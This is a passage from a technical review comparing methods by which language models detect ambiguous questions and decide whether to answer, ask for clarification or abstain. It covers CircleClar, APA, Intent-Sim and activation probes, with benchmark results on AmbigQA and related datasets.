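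Lee and colleagues get more information from a pool of answers by checking whether they conflict. Their system, ARCHIVE, collects ten candidate answers, and a smaller model judges whether each pair agrees, conflicts or does neither. A classifier then uses these judgements and the question itself to predict whether the question is ambiguous. This keeps compatible answers such as "Rome" and "Italy" from counting as signs of ambiguity. It also helps with an occasional mistake, because one wrong answer conflicts with the others while they still agree among themselves. But if a model makes ten different guesses about Mowgli, they all conflict with each other, and the conflicts alone can't show that the question was clear.

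## Which interpretations a model can answer, and when it should ask

Most studies score a detector against human labels, so the correct label for a question is the same for every model. But a model that has learned only about the 2016 film couldn't answer the snake question even if the user specified the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues therefore separate a question's ambiguity from the part of it that a particular model can resolve.

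### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question admits. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a given model can produce. If p* is the true distribution of answers to question x and p is the model's distribution, the two sets of answers are

W(x) = {y : p*(y|x) > 0}

M(x) = {y in W(x) : p(y|x) > 0}

For the snake question, W contains Holloway and Johansson. M contains both names if the model has information about both films, one name if it has information about only one, and nothing if it has information about neither. Wrong answers never count, however often the model gives them. "Greater than zero" has to mean "more than negligible" here, because a language model gives almost any string a tiny probability.

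The formula for M doesn't quite match the idea behind it. Suppose a model always answers the original question with "Holloway" but reliably answers "Johansson" when the question names the 2016 film. The formula gives a model ambiguity of 1, because the model never answers "Johansson" to the original question. In their experiments, Tang and colleagues instead count an answer if the model reliably gives it to the right clarified question, which makes the ambiguity 2. This count is more useful because the model could answer for whichever film the user chose.

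On AmbigQA, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the average number listed. Similarly, *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* argues that most sentences, if not all, are ambiguous by the rules of the language, but that human listeners need not notice.

### Three conditions on a clarification

Earlier work used clarifications without defining them precisely. Tang and colleagues set three conditions:

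- Uniqueness: a clarification has exactly one correct answer. "Who voiced Kaa in the *Jungle Book* film?" fails, because there are still two films.
- Faithfulness: that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it is the wrong one for the snake.
- Answer equivalence: two clarifications count as the same if they have the same answer, and as different otherwise.

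Together these conditions give a one-to-one match between the correct answers and the groups of equivalent clarifications. By uniqueness and faithfulness, each clarification leads to one answer in W. By answer equivalence, all the clarifications in a group lead to the same answer, and two different groups can't share one. If every answer in W also has at least one clarification, no answer is left out. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from how the third condition is defined. In practice, the match lets a program start from an answer and look for the interpretation behind it, instead of generating the interpretations first.

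The third condition has a drawback when two interpretations share an answer. "In which year did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the London premiere or to the general release. Both were in 2001, so the two interpretations count as one and the world ambiguity is 1. But this is the right result for a program deciding whether to ask the user, since the user's reply wouldn't change the answer.

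Treating two interpretations as equivalent because their answers match is less clearly right when the match is a coincidence. Suppose a hospital database returns 412 adult patients whether "over 18" means age now or age at diagnosis. The two counts could differ next month, and a user who saved the query with the wrong meaning would then get the wrong number. Tang and colleagues merged rewrites that led to the same answer when they corrected the AmbigQA questions by hand. But in their prompt for comparing database queries, they instruct the judge not to accept "accidental result equality" when the queries mean different things. For databases, they therefore treat an "answer" as closer to the meaning of the query than to the number it returns.

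Faithfulness is also weaker than its name suggests, because it compares only answers. For example, "Who voiced Winnie the Pooh in Disney's 1966 short?" has one correct answer, Sterling Holloway, which is also a correct answer to the snake question, so it meets all three conditions. Tang and colleagues concede that a valid clarification could in theory have an unrelated meaning, but say this doesn't happen in practice because their program writes each clarification from the original question.

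### From answer to clarification and back

Their method, CircleClar, estimates M by checking whether a model can get from an answer to a clarification and back again. For ordinary questions it works as follows:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the original question. It does this six times, and the program combines the lists and merges answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, the model writes one clarification that should have that answer.
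3. The model answers each clarification R = 10 times, without seeing the candidate.
4. The program keeps a candidate if it is the most common answer to its own clarification and makes up at least 60% of the ten.

Here is how this might go for the snake question. The counts are invented.

| Candidate | Lists naming it (of 6) | Clarification | Answers that return to it (of 10) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
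| Sterling Holloway | 6 | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | 10 | Yes |
| Scarlett Johansson | 3 | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film? | 9 | Yes |
| Sebastian Cabot | 1 | Who voiced the snake in Disney's first *Jungle Book*? | 1 | No |

The estimated set has two names, so the model should ask which film the user means. Johansson was in only half of the lists but still counts, because one mention is enough to make an answer a candidate. The set excludes Cabot because no reasonable interpretation leads to him, and the model answers "Holloway" when asked about the first film. The process takes 39 calls to the model (6 lists, 3 clarifications and 30 answers), not counting those that compare answers.

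The loop can fail in two ways. If the model confidently but wrongly attributes the snake's voice to Cabot, it will return his name every time and the error will survive, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The model could also reach Cabot by changing the question. He voiced the panther, so "Who voiced the panther in the 1967 film?" would return his name ten times out of ten. The loop would accept this question because it only checks whether the answer returns, not whether the question is still about the snake.

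### How well the loop works

For each question, Tang and colleagues calculated an F1 score by comparing the estimated set with a reference set of the answers the model could give. If the reference set is Holloway and Johansson and the estimate is Holloway and Cabot, precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. They tested two open Qwen3 models and two OpenAI models on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, their 100 corrected questions and 96 ambiguous database requests from AMBROSIA.

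CircleClar had the best average F1 in seven of the twelve model-dataset combinations, five of them with Qwen3 models. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, for the other two models. "One list" means asking once for all plausible answers.

| Questions | Model | 50 samples | One list | Clarification ensembling | CircleClar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, corrected | GPT-5.4 mini | 55.5 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
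| AmbigQA, corrected | GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| AmbigQA, original | GPT-5.4 mini | 39.6 | 38.3 | 55.2 | 46.6 |
| AmbigQA, original | GPT-5.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 49.3 |
| AMBROSIA | GPT-5.4 mini | 36.1 | 53.3 | 41.8 | 56.4 |
| AMBROSIA | GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 48.6 |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, CircleClar never came first. On the corrected questions, its precision was slightly higher than that of clarification ensembling (80.9% against 78.5%), but its recall was much lower (67.6% against 84.8%). GPT-5.5's lists left out answers that it could give when the interpretation was spelled out. Clarification ensembling starts by generating interpretations and seems to find more of them. It also benefited from a threshold tuned for each model and dataset, while CircleClar's stayed at 60%. However, changing the threshold can't recover an answer that CircleClar never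 listed.

The filter matters most for weak models, which list more wrong answers. On 100 questions labelled unambiguous, CircleClar had an F1 of 68.7% with the smaller Qwen3 model, compared with 54.2% for the next best method. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 87.2%, slightly below simple sampling at 88.7%.

To build the reference sets, Tang and colleagues gave each model the dataset's own clarifications and kept an answer if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can answer, but it gives CircleClar some advantage, because CircleClar's last step applies the same test with a looser threshold.

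### Detecting what the model can't settle

The size of the estimated set can also serve as an ambiguity score. Tang and colleagues tested it the same way as CLARA's dispersion score, counting a question as ambiguous only if the reference set had at least two answers. CircleClar had the highest AUROC overall. On the corrected questions, it beat the other methods with every model.

People had labelled all of these questions ambiguous, so the test measured whether a method could tell questions to which the model could give two or more correct answers from those to which it could give one or none. A perfect detector of ambiguous questions would have given them all a high score, so its AUROC would have been about 0.5.

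The set also suggests what the model should do: abstain if the set is empty, answer if it has one answer, and ask for clarification if it has more. Tang and colleagues scored these choices by balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the three correct actions, so always choosing the same action gets 33.3%. CircleClar did best in most settings. Explaining the rule in a prompt and letting the model apply it was hardly better than a generic instruction to answer, clarify or abstain.

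Choosing the right action is easier than knowing the right answers. A program that finds Holloway and Cabot will correctly ask the user which film they mean, even though it has the wrong answer for one of the films. When Tang and colleagues also required the answers to be correct, CircleClar was generally the strongest of the set-building methods on the corrected questions, but its results on the original AmbigQA were mixed.

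The rule for a single answer is the most debatable part. Under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Johansson" without asking, because it has no other answer to offer. But a user who meant the 1967 film then gets a wrong name, stated confidently, which detecting ambiguity was supposed to prevent. A model may also know that there was an earlier film without knowing its cast. Tang and colleagues note that their definition leaves out interpretations a model can recognise but can't answer. Model ambiguity is therefore a good guide to what a model can offer by itself, but what the user needs still depends on world ambiguity. Whichever film the user meant, "In the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson" would be a better answer than the name alone, and a model with a search tool could look up the other film.

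### Training a model on the ambiguity it perceives

Kim and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that whether a question is ambiguous depends on the model, an idea they called "perceived ambiguity". In their example, a model should find a question about a "national championship" ambiguous if it knows about both tennis and golf championships, but not if it knows about only one. They chose training examples using their information gain score, which measures how much a model's average entropy per word falls after it disambiguates a question itself.

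The method, APA, starts with questions the model handles badly, including ambiguous ones it answered without asking for clarification. The model rewrites each question to be more specific, and the program keeps the questions whose gain is above a threshold, regardless of their label. The model then writes a clarifying question based on the difference between the two versions. For example, it rewrote "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book, then wrote a clarifying question about which edition the user wanted. The researchers trained the model on these examples and an equal number of questions it already handled well.

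The best evidence for using the model's own assessment comes from comparing ways to choose the same number of ambiguous training examples. The table shows Llama 2 (7B)'s F1 for detecting ambiguous questions after training. GPT-4o made the trivia questions ambiguous, and the answers to the others depend on location.

| Ambiguous training examples | Trivia | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous, lowest gain | 70.3 | 35.0 |
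| Labelled ambiguous, chosen at random | 72.1 | 39.3 |
| Labelled ambiguous, highest gain | 74.0 | 41.0 |
| High gain, any label (APA) | 75.7 | 43.1 |

The differences are small, and results varied by one or two points between training runs, but the order was the same on all four datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that learning to ask about questions a model doesn't perceive as ambiguous harms the model. The evidence for this score is less consistent. Choosing labelled examples by the entropy of the model's answers gave 75.0 on the trivia questions, almost the same as APA. With Mistral 7B the gap was much wider, at 67.2 against 82.1 or more.

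The score doesn't clearly measure what a model knows, either. A longer question can score well just because it is easier to predict, so a model that knows only the 2016 film could get a positive gain by adding "2016" to the snake question. CircleClar would find one answer in the same situation.

Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with a modified version of APA that measures the fall in the semantic entropy of the answers instead of the entropy of the words. This fixes the problem of predictable wording, but the score can't detect ambiguity when the model always gives the same answer to the original question.

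### When is a clarifying question worth asking?

Even a model that knows every answer shouldn't always ask. "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia, so asking which Boston would be tiresome. CircleClar treats all the answers in a set equally, so it doesn't account for how likely each interpretation is. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, define the task as predicting how much a clarification would improve the answer. By this standard, a clarifying question is worth asking only if the model would be wrong without it and right after the user's reply.

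How often that happens depends on how many users have an unusual meaning in mind. Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 a clarifying question and the user's reply for every AmbigQA question. When they assumed the user meant the interpretation behind the answer in the original Google dataset, usually a common one, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. When they gave every listed interpretation equal weight, however rare, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%, almost twice the gain.

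Their method, Intent-Sim, has the model play both sides of the conversation. The model writes one clarifying question and then samples ten replies that a user might give. A smaller model groups the replies by meaning, and the entropy of the groups is the score. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the printed example, 80% of the simulated users meant awards won, so the entropy is

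−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

Unlike a count of interpretations, the score stays low when one meaning dominates.

In the Grammy example, the clarifying question probably introduced the second meaning, since a nomination isn't an award that someone has. Because the model must always write a clarifying question, it may do the same when the request is clear. The score also doesn't measure whether the model can use the reply. Simulated users could split evenly between two films even if the model can't answer questions about either one.

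Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim on question answering, on AmbiEnt's sentence pairs and on translation, using GPT-3 and two chat versions of Llama 2. They supplied good clarifying questions, written by a model given the true interpretations, so that the test covered only the decision whether to ask. AUROC here measures how well a score identifies the answers that clarification improves.

Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of the six settings, but all the scores were low. Its best was 0.628, for GPT-3 on AmbigQA, where the plain entropy of sampled answers got 0.625. If GPT-3 could ask about only 30% of the questions, using either score to choose them would give 49% of the improvement available from asking about all of them, compared with 30% for choosing at random. Intent-Sim had a larger lead with Llama 2 (7B) on AmbiEnt, 0.531 against 0.477, but both scores are close to guessing. These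 are old models, and newer ones might simulate users better.

### Showing a model its own answers

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses belief-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question ten times and then sees all ten answers in a new prompt, rather than a score computed from them. It then decides whether to answer, ask the user a question or decline. If it asks, it can sample ten more answers after the user's reply and then either answer or decline. The same model reads its own answers and acts on them, whereas Nan and colleagues had a second model diagnose why answers differ.

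The researchers tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions. For each ambiguous question, they chose one interpretation as the user's intended meaning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the user. Without special prompts, models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ranges cover three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Plain answer | Answer to the clarified question | Three options, no samples | Three options, with samples |
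|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 54.9–55.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 40.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 58.8–63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.4–69.8 |

The accuracy figures leave out the questions a model declined, which helps explain why some of the improvements look enormous. If a model would get 40 of 100 questions right and declines 40, of which it would have got 5 right, its accuracy rises from 40% to 35/60, or 58%, with no new correct answers. Baan and colleagues found that declining accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen models. Declining is still useful, because the models mostly declined questions they would have got wrong. Qwen3-8B's plain answers were correct on only 8.6% of the questions it declined, compared with 57.2% of those it chose to answer.

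It also explains how the method could do better than answering clarified questions, which might seem to be an upper limit. A model that received a clarified question had to answer it even if it didn't know the answer. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from the clarified questions, so its main problem was missing knowledge.

Gemini was the strongest model and benefited most from clarified questions. For Gemini, most of the improvement came from offering the three options. Adding the ten samples raised accuracy by only another 1.0 to 2.4 points.

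Seeing their own sampled answers didn't help the models much in deciding when to ask. Of the questions Gemini chose to ask about, 76.7% were ambiguous when it saw only the question and 63.9% when it also saw its answers. The share also fell for the two Qwen models and OLMo 3, but rose slightly for the two OLMo 2 models. For comparison, Baan and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in their data at 58.5%, but their results for OLMo 2 (13B) imply that it was at most about 55% after they removed questions with conflicting labels.

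Models sometimes invent ambiguities to explain their own mistakes. When a model's ten answers named different actors for the same film character, it sometimes asked about adaptations that don't exist. Prompting models to find an interpretation behind each group of answers made this worse, because they could almost always think of one. Their clarifying questions were generally useful when the answers included context such as "in the US" or "in Canada", but asking for one-sentence answers often removed that context.

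The other difficulty is that Gemini's ten sampled answers all made the same claim for about half of the questions. Ten matching answers give a model little reason to ask for clarification, unless some of them mention another interpretation.

In Tang and colleagues' test of the three actions, this method scored close to a policy that always chooses the same action. The two results are compatible because balanced accuracy gives each action equal weight, so it penalises confusion between asking and declining. Baan and colleagues themselves describe choosing between those two actions as the unsolved part.

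### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might also notice that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) ran two tests on ten models, using 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous AmbigQA questions. In the first, the models responded to each question, and another model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows the results for six of the models, in percent.

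| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Average of the two | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 61.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 54.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 53.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 50.8 | 1.9 |

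The second and last columns differ greatly for every model except GPT-4, which rarely judged any question ambiguous. But it would be too strong to say that most of these models knew which questions were ambiguous. GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 51.8% of the clear ones and 52.2% of the dataset's clarified questions. For all ten models, the average of the accuracy on ambiguous questions and the accuracy on clear ones was between 50.8% and 62.2%, and guessing would score 50%. AmbigQA's noisy labels probably account for some of this, but if GPT-4.1 asked for clarification every time it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask needlessly about half of the time when the question was clear.

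Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. Adding Wikipedia passages made almost all the models ask even less often, and it reduced the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognised from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question can be answered. They attribute the low rate of asking to training that rewards responses people find helpful, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

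The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. However, *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten models still asked too rarely, and more so as conversations got longer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that prompting alone made models either ask about every question or ask something too vague to help. They instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks about questions labelled ambiguous and answers the rest. The other measures, in bits, how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, so a rise from 25% to 50% counts as 1 bit.

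Training can make a model ask much more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asks would score 100% on this measure, so clear instructions have to be counted too. Across both kinds, the agent made the right choice 83.95% of the time, and other methods with similar asking rates were often much less accurate.

Asking more questions isn't always better, even when a request is ambiguous. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries tended to stop asking before they had resolved every ambiguity, so the researchers made them ask a fixed number of questions. When the agents asked two questions per request, most were about ambiguities that annotators had marked. When they asked ten, an average of 4.8 were about marked ambiguities, 2.9 were about things that didn't matter, and 1.8 were questions the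 user couldn't answer.

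## Query changes and response sampling compared

A detector can measure how much the rewritten questions differ from one another, how much the answers vary across rewrites, or how much the answers vary when the model is asked the original question repeatedly. Ambiguity and missing knowledge affect these measures differently, and the measures require different amounts of computation.

### Four kinds of question

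The table shows the hoped-for results, assuming that the rewrites cover every interpretation and add nothing else, that the model guesses when it doesn't know an answer, and that it alternates between the answers to an ambiguous question. "Answers across rewrites" means the between-rewrite term.

| Kind of question | Example | Rewritten questions | Answers across rewrites | Answers to the original |
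|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interpretation, known answer | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | Low | Low | Low |
| One interpretation, unknown answer | Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film? | Low | Low | High |
| Several interpretations, different answers | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | High | High | High |
| Several interpretations, same answer | In which year did the first Harry Potter film come out? | High | Low | Low |

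Response sampling doesn't distinguish the Mowgli question from the snake question, so a system that relied on it would ask the user to clarify the Mowgli question, which is already clear. The spread of the rewritten questions doesn't distinguish the snake question from the Harry Potter question, so a system that used it might ask whether the user meant the London premiere or the general release, although both were in 2001. The between-rewrite term is the only measure that is high for the snake question alone. It doesn't distinguish the Harry Potter question from the first question in the table, but a system should answer both without asking for clarification.

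Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the labels. AmbigQA's workers looked for multiple answers, so they would probably have called the Harry Potter question unambiguous. If a dataset instead labelled questions as ambiguous when they had multiple interpretations, a method that compares answers would miss this one.

With an ideal model, the first and last measures together would be enough, because each kind of question has its own combination of the two, and the model would not need to answer the rewrites. Li and colleagues propose roughly this, combining Semantic Volume on extensions with Semantic Volume on answers. But if the model always answers the snake question with "Holloway", the spread of its answers drops to zero, and these two measures can't distinguish the question from the Harry Potter one. The best reason to have the model answer the rewrites too is that this would still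 tell the two questions apart, because the model may say "Johansson" once a rewrite names the 2016 film.

Results are also less clear-cut in practice than the Mowgli row suggests, because a model that knows little about a film may invent different details each time it extends the question. The between-rewrite term can also be too high when it is estimated from only a few answers per rewrite. Suppose a model splits its guesses evenly between two names, whatever the wording, and gives five answers to each of three clarifications. The true between-rewrite term is zero, but the estimate averages about 0.12 bits because small samples differ by chance. The error is largest when the model makes up a new name every time, which gives the highest possible score.

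None of the three measures can detect a confident mistake. A model that always gives the same wrong name for Mowgli produces the same results as one that knows the answer. This is harmless when looking for ambiguous questions, but not when looking for wrong answers.

No study covered so far has sorted its questions into these four groups and applied all three measures to them, so it is hard to know how common each confusion is. Tang and colleagues' reference sets, which record the interpretations a particular model can answer, would be a good starting point for such a study.

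### Counting the calls

The number of language model calls per question is a simple measure of how much compute a method uses. The table leaves out the calls that group answers by meaning.

| Method | Calls for one question | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Response sampling | K answers | 10 |
| Query extension | N rewrites and no answers | 20 |
| Rule-based edits | 5 answers to the original and 1 to each edit | Up to 16 |
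| Clarification ensembling | 1 list of c clarifications, then c × s answers | 21 (c = 2, s = 10) |
| ShaQ | s answers for each of mⁿ combinations | 15, 45 or 135 for one, two or three phrases |

The number of answers ShaQ needs grows quickly because n ambiguous phrases with m premises each have mⁿ combinations. At Lee, Yoon and Lee's settings of m = 3 and s = 5, a fourth phrase would bring the total to 405 answers. ShaQ also needs a few calls to mark the phrases and write the premises. If a question seems clear and ShaQ marks no phrase, it needs no answers.

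The Shapley value requires an entropy for every set of clarified phrases, including sets that leave some phrases unclear. Each phrase can have any of its m premises or none, so querying the model separately in every case would take s(m + 1)ⁿ answers, or 320 for three phrases. ShaQ instead reuses the answers to fully clarified questions. For example, to estimate how the model would answer if the user specified the Harry Potter film but not the country, it pools the answers for the film in Britain and the film in the United States. Pooling also ensures that clarifying a phrase never appears to add uncertainty, because the entropy of a pool is never lower than the average entropy of its parts.

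Calls also differ in how much computation they need. An extension of 30 or 40 words takes longer to generate than a name. All of ShaQ's prompts for one question begin with the same text, so a server can process that part once and reuse the result. Lee, Yoon and Lee report about 20,200 requests for their main AmbigQA experiment with GPT-4, or roughly 100 per question for all the methods together.

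Published comparisons rarely use the same number of answers for each method. Lee, Yoon and Lee collected ten answers for response sampling, 15 for clarification ensembling and up to 5 × 3ⁿ for ShaQ, where n is the number of ambiguous phrases in the question. They gave the two clarification methods the same settings, but these produce the same number of answers only when n is 1. Chen and colleagues compared ten answers to the original question with up to 16 for their rule-based detector.

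Extra answers barely helped semantic entropy in Walha and colleagues' test, so unequal budgets probably don't explain much of the clarification methods' lead. Budgets still matter to anyone paying to run these methods.

A single prompt can also do about as well as sampling ten answers. Chen and colleagues tested proactive chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons about whether the question is ambiguous before it answers or asks for clarification. Averaged over their two text and two image datasets, the prompt had an AUROC of 0.574 with the Qwen models and 0.585 with the Llama and InternVL models, compared with 0.556 and 0.588 for the eigenvalue score on ten sampled answers. The rules scored 0.641 and 0.621, which is 0.067 and 0.036 higher than the prompt, but they took up to 16 calls.

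### AmbigQA scores across studies

Many of these studies report an AUROC for detecting AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, and the next table compares their results. For Semantic Volume, the AUROC comes from its yes-or-no labels, and the model listed is the one that wrote the extensions.

| Study | Model | Questions | Added context | Semantic entropy of answers | Query-side method | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
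| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 200 | None | 0.549 | Clarification ensembling | 0.717 |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 200 | None | 0.533 | Spectral Uncertainty | 0.692 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Gemma E4B | 1,971 | None | 0.487 | Specification term | 0.668 |
| Lee, Yoon and Lee | GPT-4 | 200 | None | 0.572 | ShaQ | 0.658 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 500 | Wikipedia passage | 0.491 | Rule-based edits | 0.630 |
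| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 500 | Wikipedia passage | 0.556 | Rule-based edits | 0.516 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | Wikipedia passage | 0.558 | Rule-based edits | 0.501 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,000 | None | – | Semantic Volume | 0.557 |

The studies used different models, questions and sampling settings, so the last column doesn't rank the methods. In the semantic entropy column, the results range from 0.487 to 0.572 even though the method and dataset are nominally the same in every row. A gap of 0.08 between two rows can therefore appear without any difference in method. Chance also affects the results, with a margin of error of about 0.08 for 200 questions, 0.05 for 500 and 0.03 for 1,971.

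Adding passages also changes the task, because a passage can make clear what a question means, while AmbigQA's label applies to the question alone. The rule-based detector might do better on AmbigQA without passages, and clarification ensembling might do worse with them, but none of these studies tested either possibility.

Comparing two methods within a row is safer, since they at least share the answering model and the questions. The query-side method beats semantic entropy in five of the seven rows that have both figures. But in the tests by Hou and colleagues and by Walha and colleagues, the query-side method used clarifications written by a stronger model, while response sampling did not use a stronger model.

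In Lee, Yoon and Lee's main test, GPT-4 did every step. Clarification ensembling had an AUROC of 0.607, which was higher than semantic entropy's but not higher than those of the simplest response-sampling scores. Counting the different answers among ten samples and measuring how often the model repeated its first answer each got 0.609. ShaQ's lead over those two scores was 0.049, which could be due to chance. Hou and colleagues had found a gap of 0.131 between clarification ensembling and repetition, probably in part because they used a stronger rewriting model and closely matched examples in its prompt.

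F1 is also hard to compare across methods. Lee, Yoon and Lee report a "best F1" of 44.6 for semantic entropy, but always answering "ambiguous" scores about 67 on a balanced set, so their threshold search evidently didn't include that option. ShaQ's 70.4 is therefore much less impressive than its 26-point lead over semantic entropy suggests.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest models Lee, Yoon and Lee tested were GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both small versions. Tang and colleagues tested which interpretations the larger GPT-5.5 could answer, but did not use it to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

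It is unclear which approach would benefit more from stronger models. A model that knows more needs to guess less often, so it should give inconsistent answers to fewer clear questions, which would help every method that compares answers. But if the model also settles on one interpretation more firmly, response sampling will miss more ambiguous questions. This should affect clarifications less, as long as the model can still write more than one.

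### An evaluation of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang's evaluation of methods that use only visible output comes closer to comparing them at equal computation, although it tests whether they predict wrong answers, not whether they detect ambiguity. The response-sampling methods compared five answers to the original question. The two perturbation methods, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, also compared five answers, one to the original and one to each of four rewrites, but they had to generate the rewrites as well.

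The four models were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They answered 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage), and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). The models reasoned step by step before answering. GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers.

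Wang and Zhang ran nine response-sampling methods on the first three datasets. These include semantic entropy, the eigenvalue score and SelfCheckGPT, which measures how strongly the sampled answers contradict the main one. The table shows five of the 11 sampling and perturbation methods. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
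| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |

Overall, rewriting the question made little difference. SPUQ did slightly better than semantic entropy and slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, while Inv-Entropy had the lowest average of all 11 methods. However, the two perturbation methods were the best of the 11 on TriviaQA and the worst on CoQA.

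One possible reason is that a CoQA passage largely determines the answer, so changing the question's wording reveals little. Questions in a conversation also tend to depend on earlier turns, so rewriting can easily damage them. Rewriting helped GPT-5-mini most on TriviaQA, where SPUQ had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.708 for semantic entropy.

Other kinds of methods did better. In one, the model lists several candidate answers in a single output and divides 100% among them and "none of the above". This method's average AUROC was 0.771 with one output and 0.825 when Wang and Zhang combined five. SteerConf, which asks for an answer and a confidence level under prompts that encourage more or less caution, reached 0.826. On the multiple-choice questions, two methods designed to compare the options reached about 0.86, while semantic entropy scored 0.692. Wang and Zhang didn't run the perturbation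 methods on those questions.

Answer accuracy hardly varied, averaging around 70% on the open-ended datasets for nearly every method. The methods differed mainly in how well their scores identified wrong answers. The paper rates computational demand only as "low", "medium" or "high", without counting calls or seconds. It rates semantic entropy, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy "medium" and the single list of candidates "low / medium". Taking more samples generally improved the response-sampling scores but did not consistently improve the methods that ask for a stated confidence.

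These results are weak evidence about detecting ambiguity, because they measure how well methods predict errors on clear questions. That task requires separating the first row of the four-case table from the second, and the ideal between-rewrite term is low in both. A perfect ambiguity detector would therefore do no better than guessing. SPUQ does well because its score reflects any disagreement among the answers, including disagreement caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Wang and Zhang call for methods that distinguish ambiguous prompts from missing knowledge using only a model's visible behaviour.

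### Reading ambiguity from a model's activations

A detector that reads a model's internal activations may not need any rewrites or sampled answers. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector for medical questions, where missing details can make an answer dangerous. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" leaves out the person's age and other conditions.

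A language model, such as GPT-4o, wrote a vague version of each clear question taken from three public medical datasets. It could remove clinical details, replace specific descriptions with general ones or add a mild contradiction. People then checked whether the new versions kept the topic, were ambiguous and read fluently, with agreement rates above 95%.

The detector is a linear probe. It takes the activations a at the last position of the prompt, in one layer of the model, and computes

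score = σ(w · a + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled questions, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and kept the one that worked best. The main experiments used 960 training questions.

The table compares the probe with two other methods on the questions derived from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. "Asking" means prompting the model to judge the question's ambiguity. Times are in seconds per question on one graphics processor.

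| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, asking | AUROC, probe | Time, semantic entropy | Time, asking | Time, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.548 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.560 | 0.749 | 0.989 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.612 | 0.546 | 0.998 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
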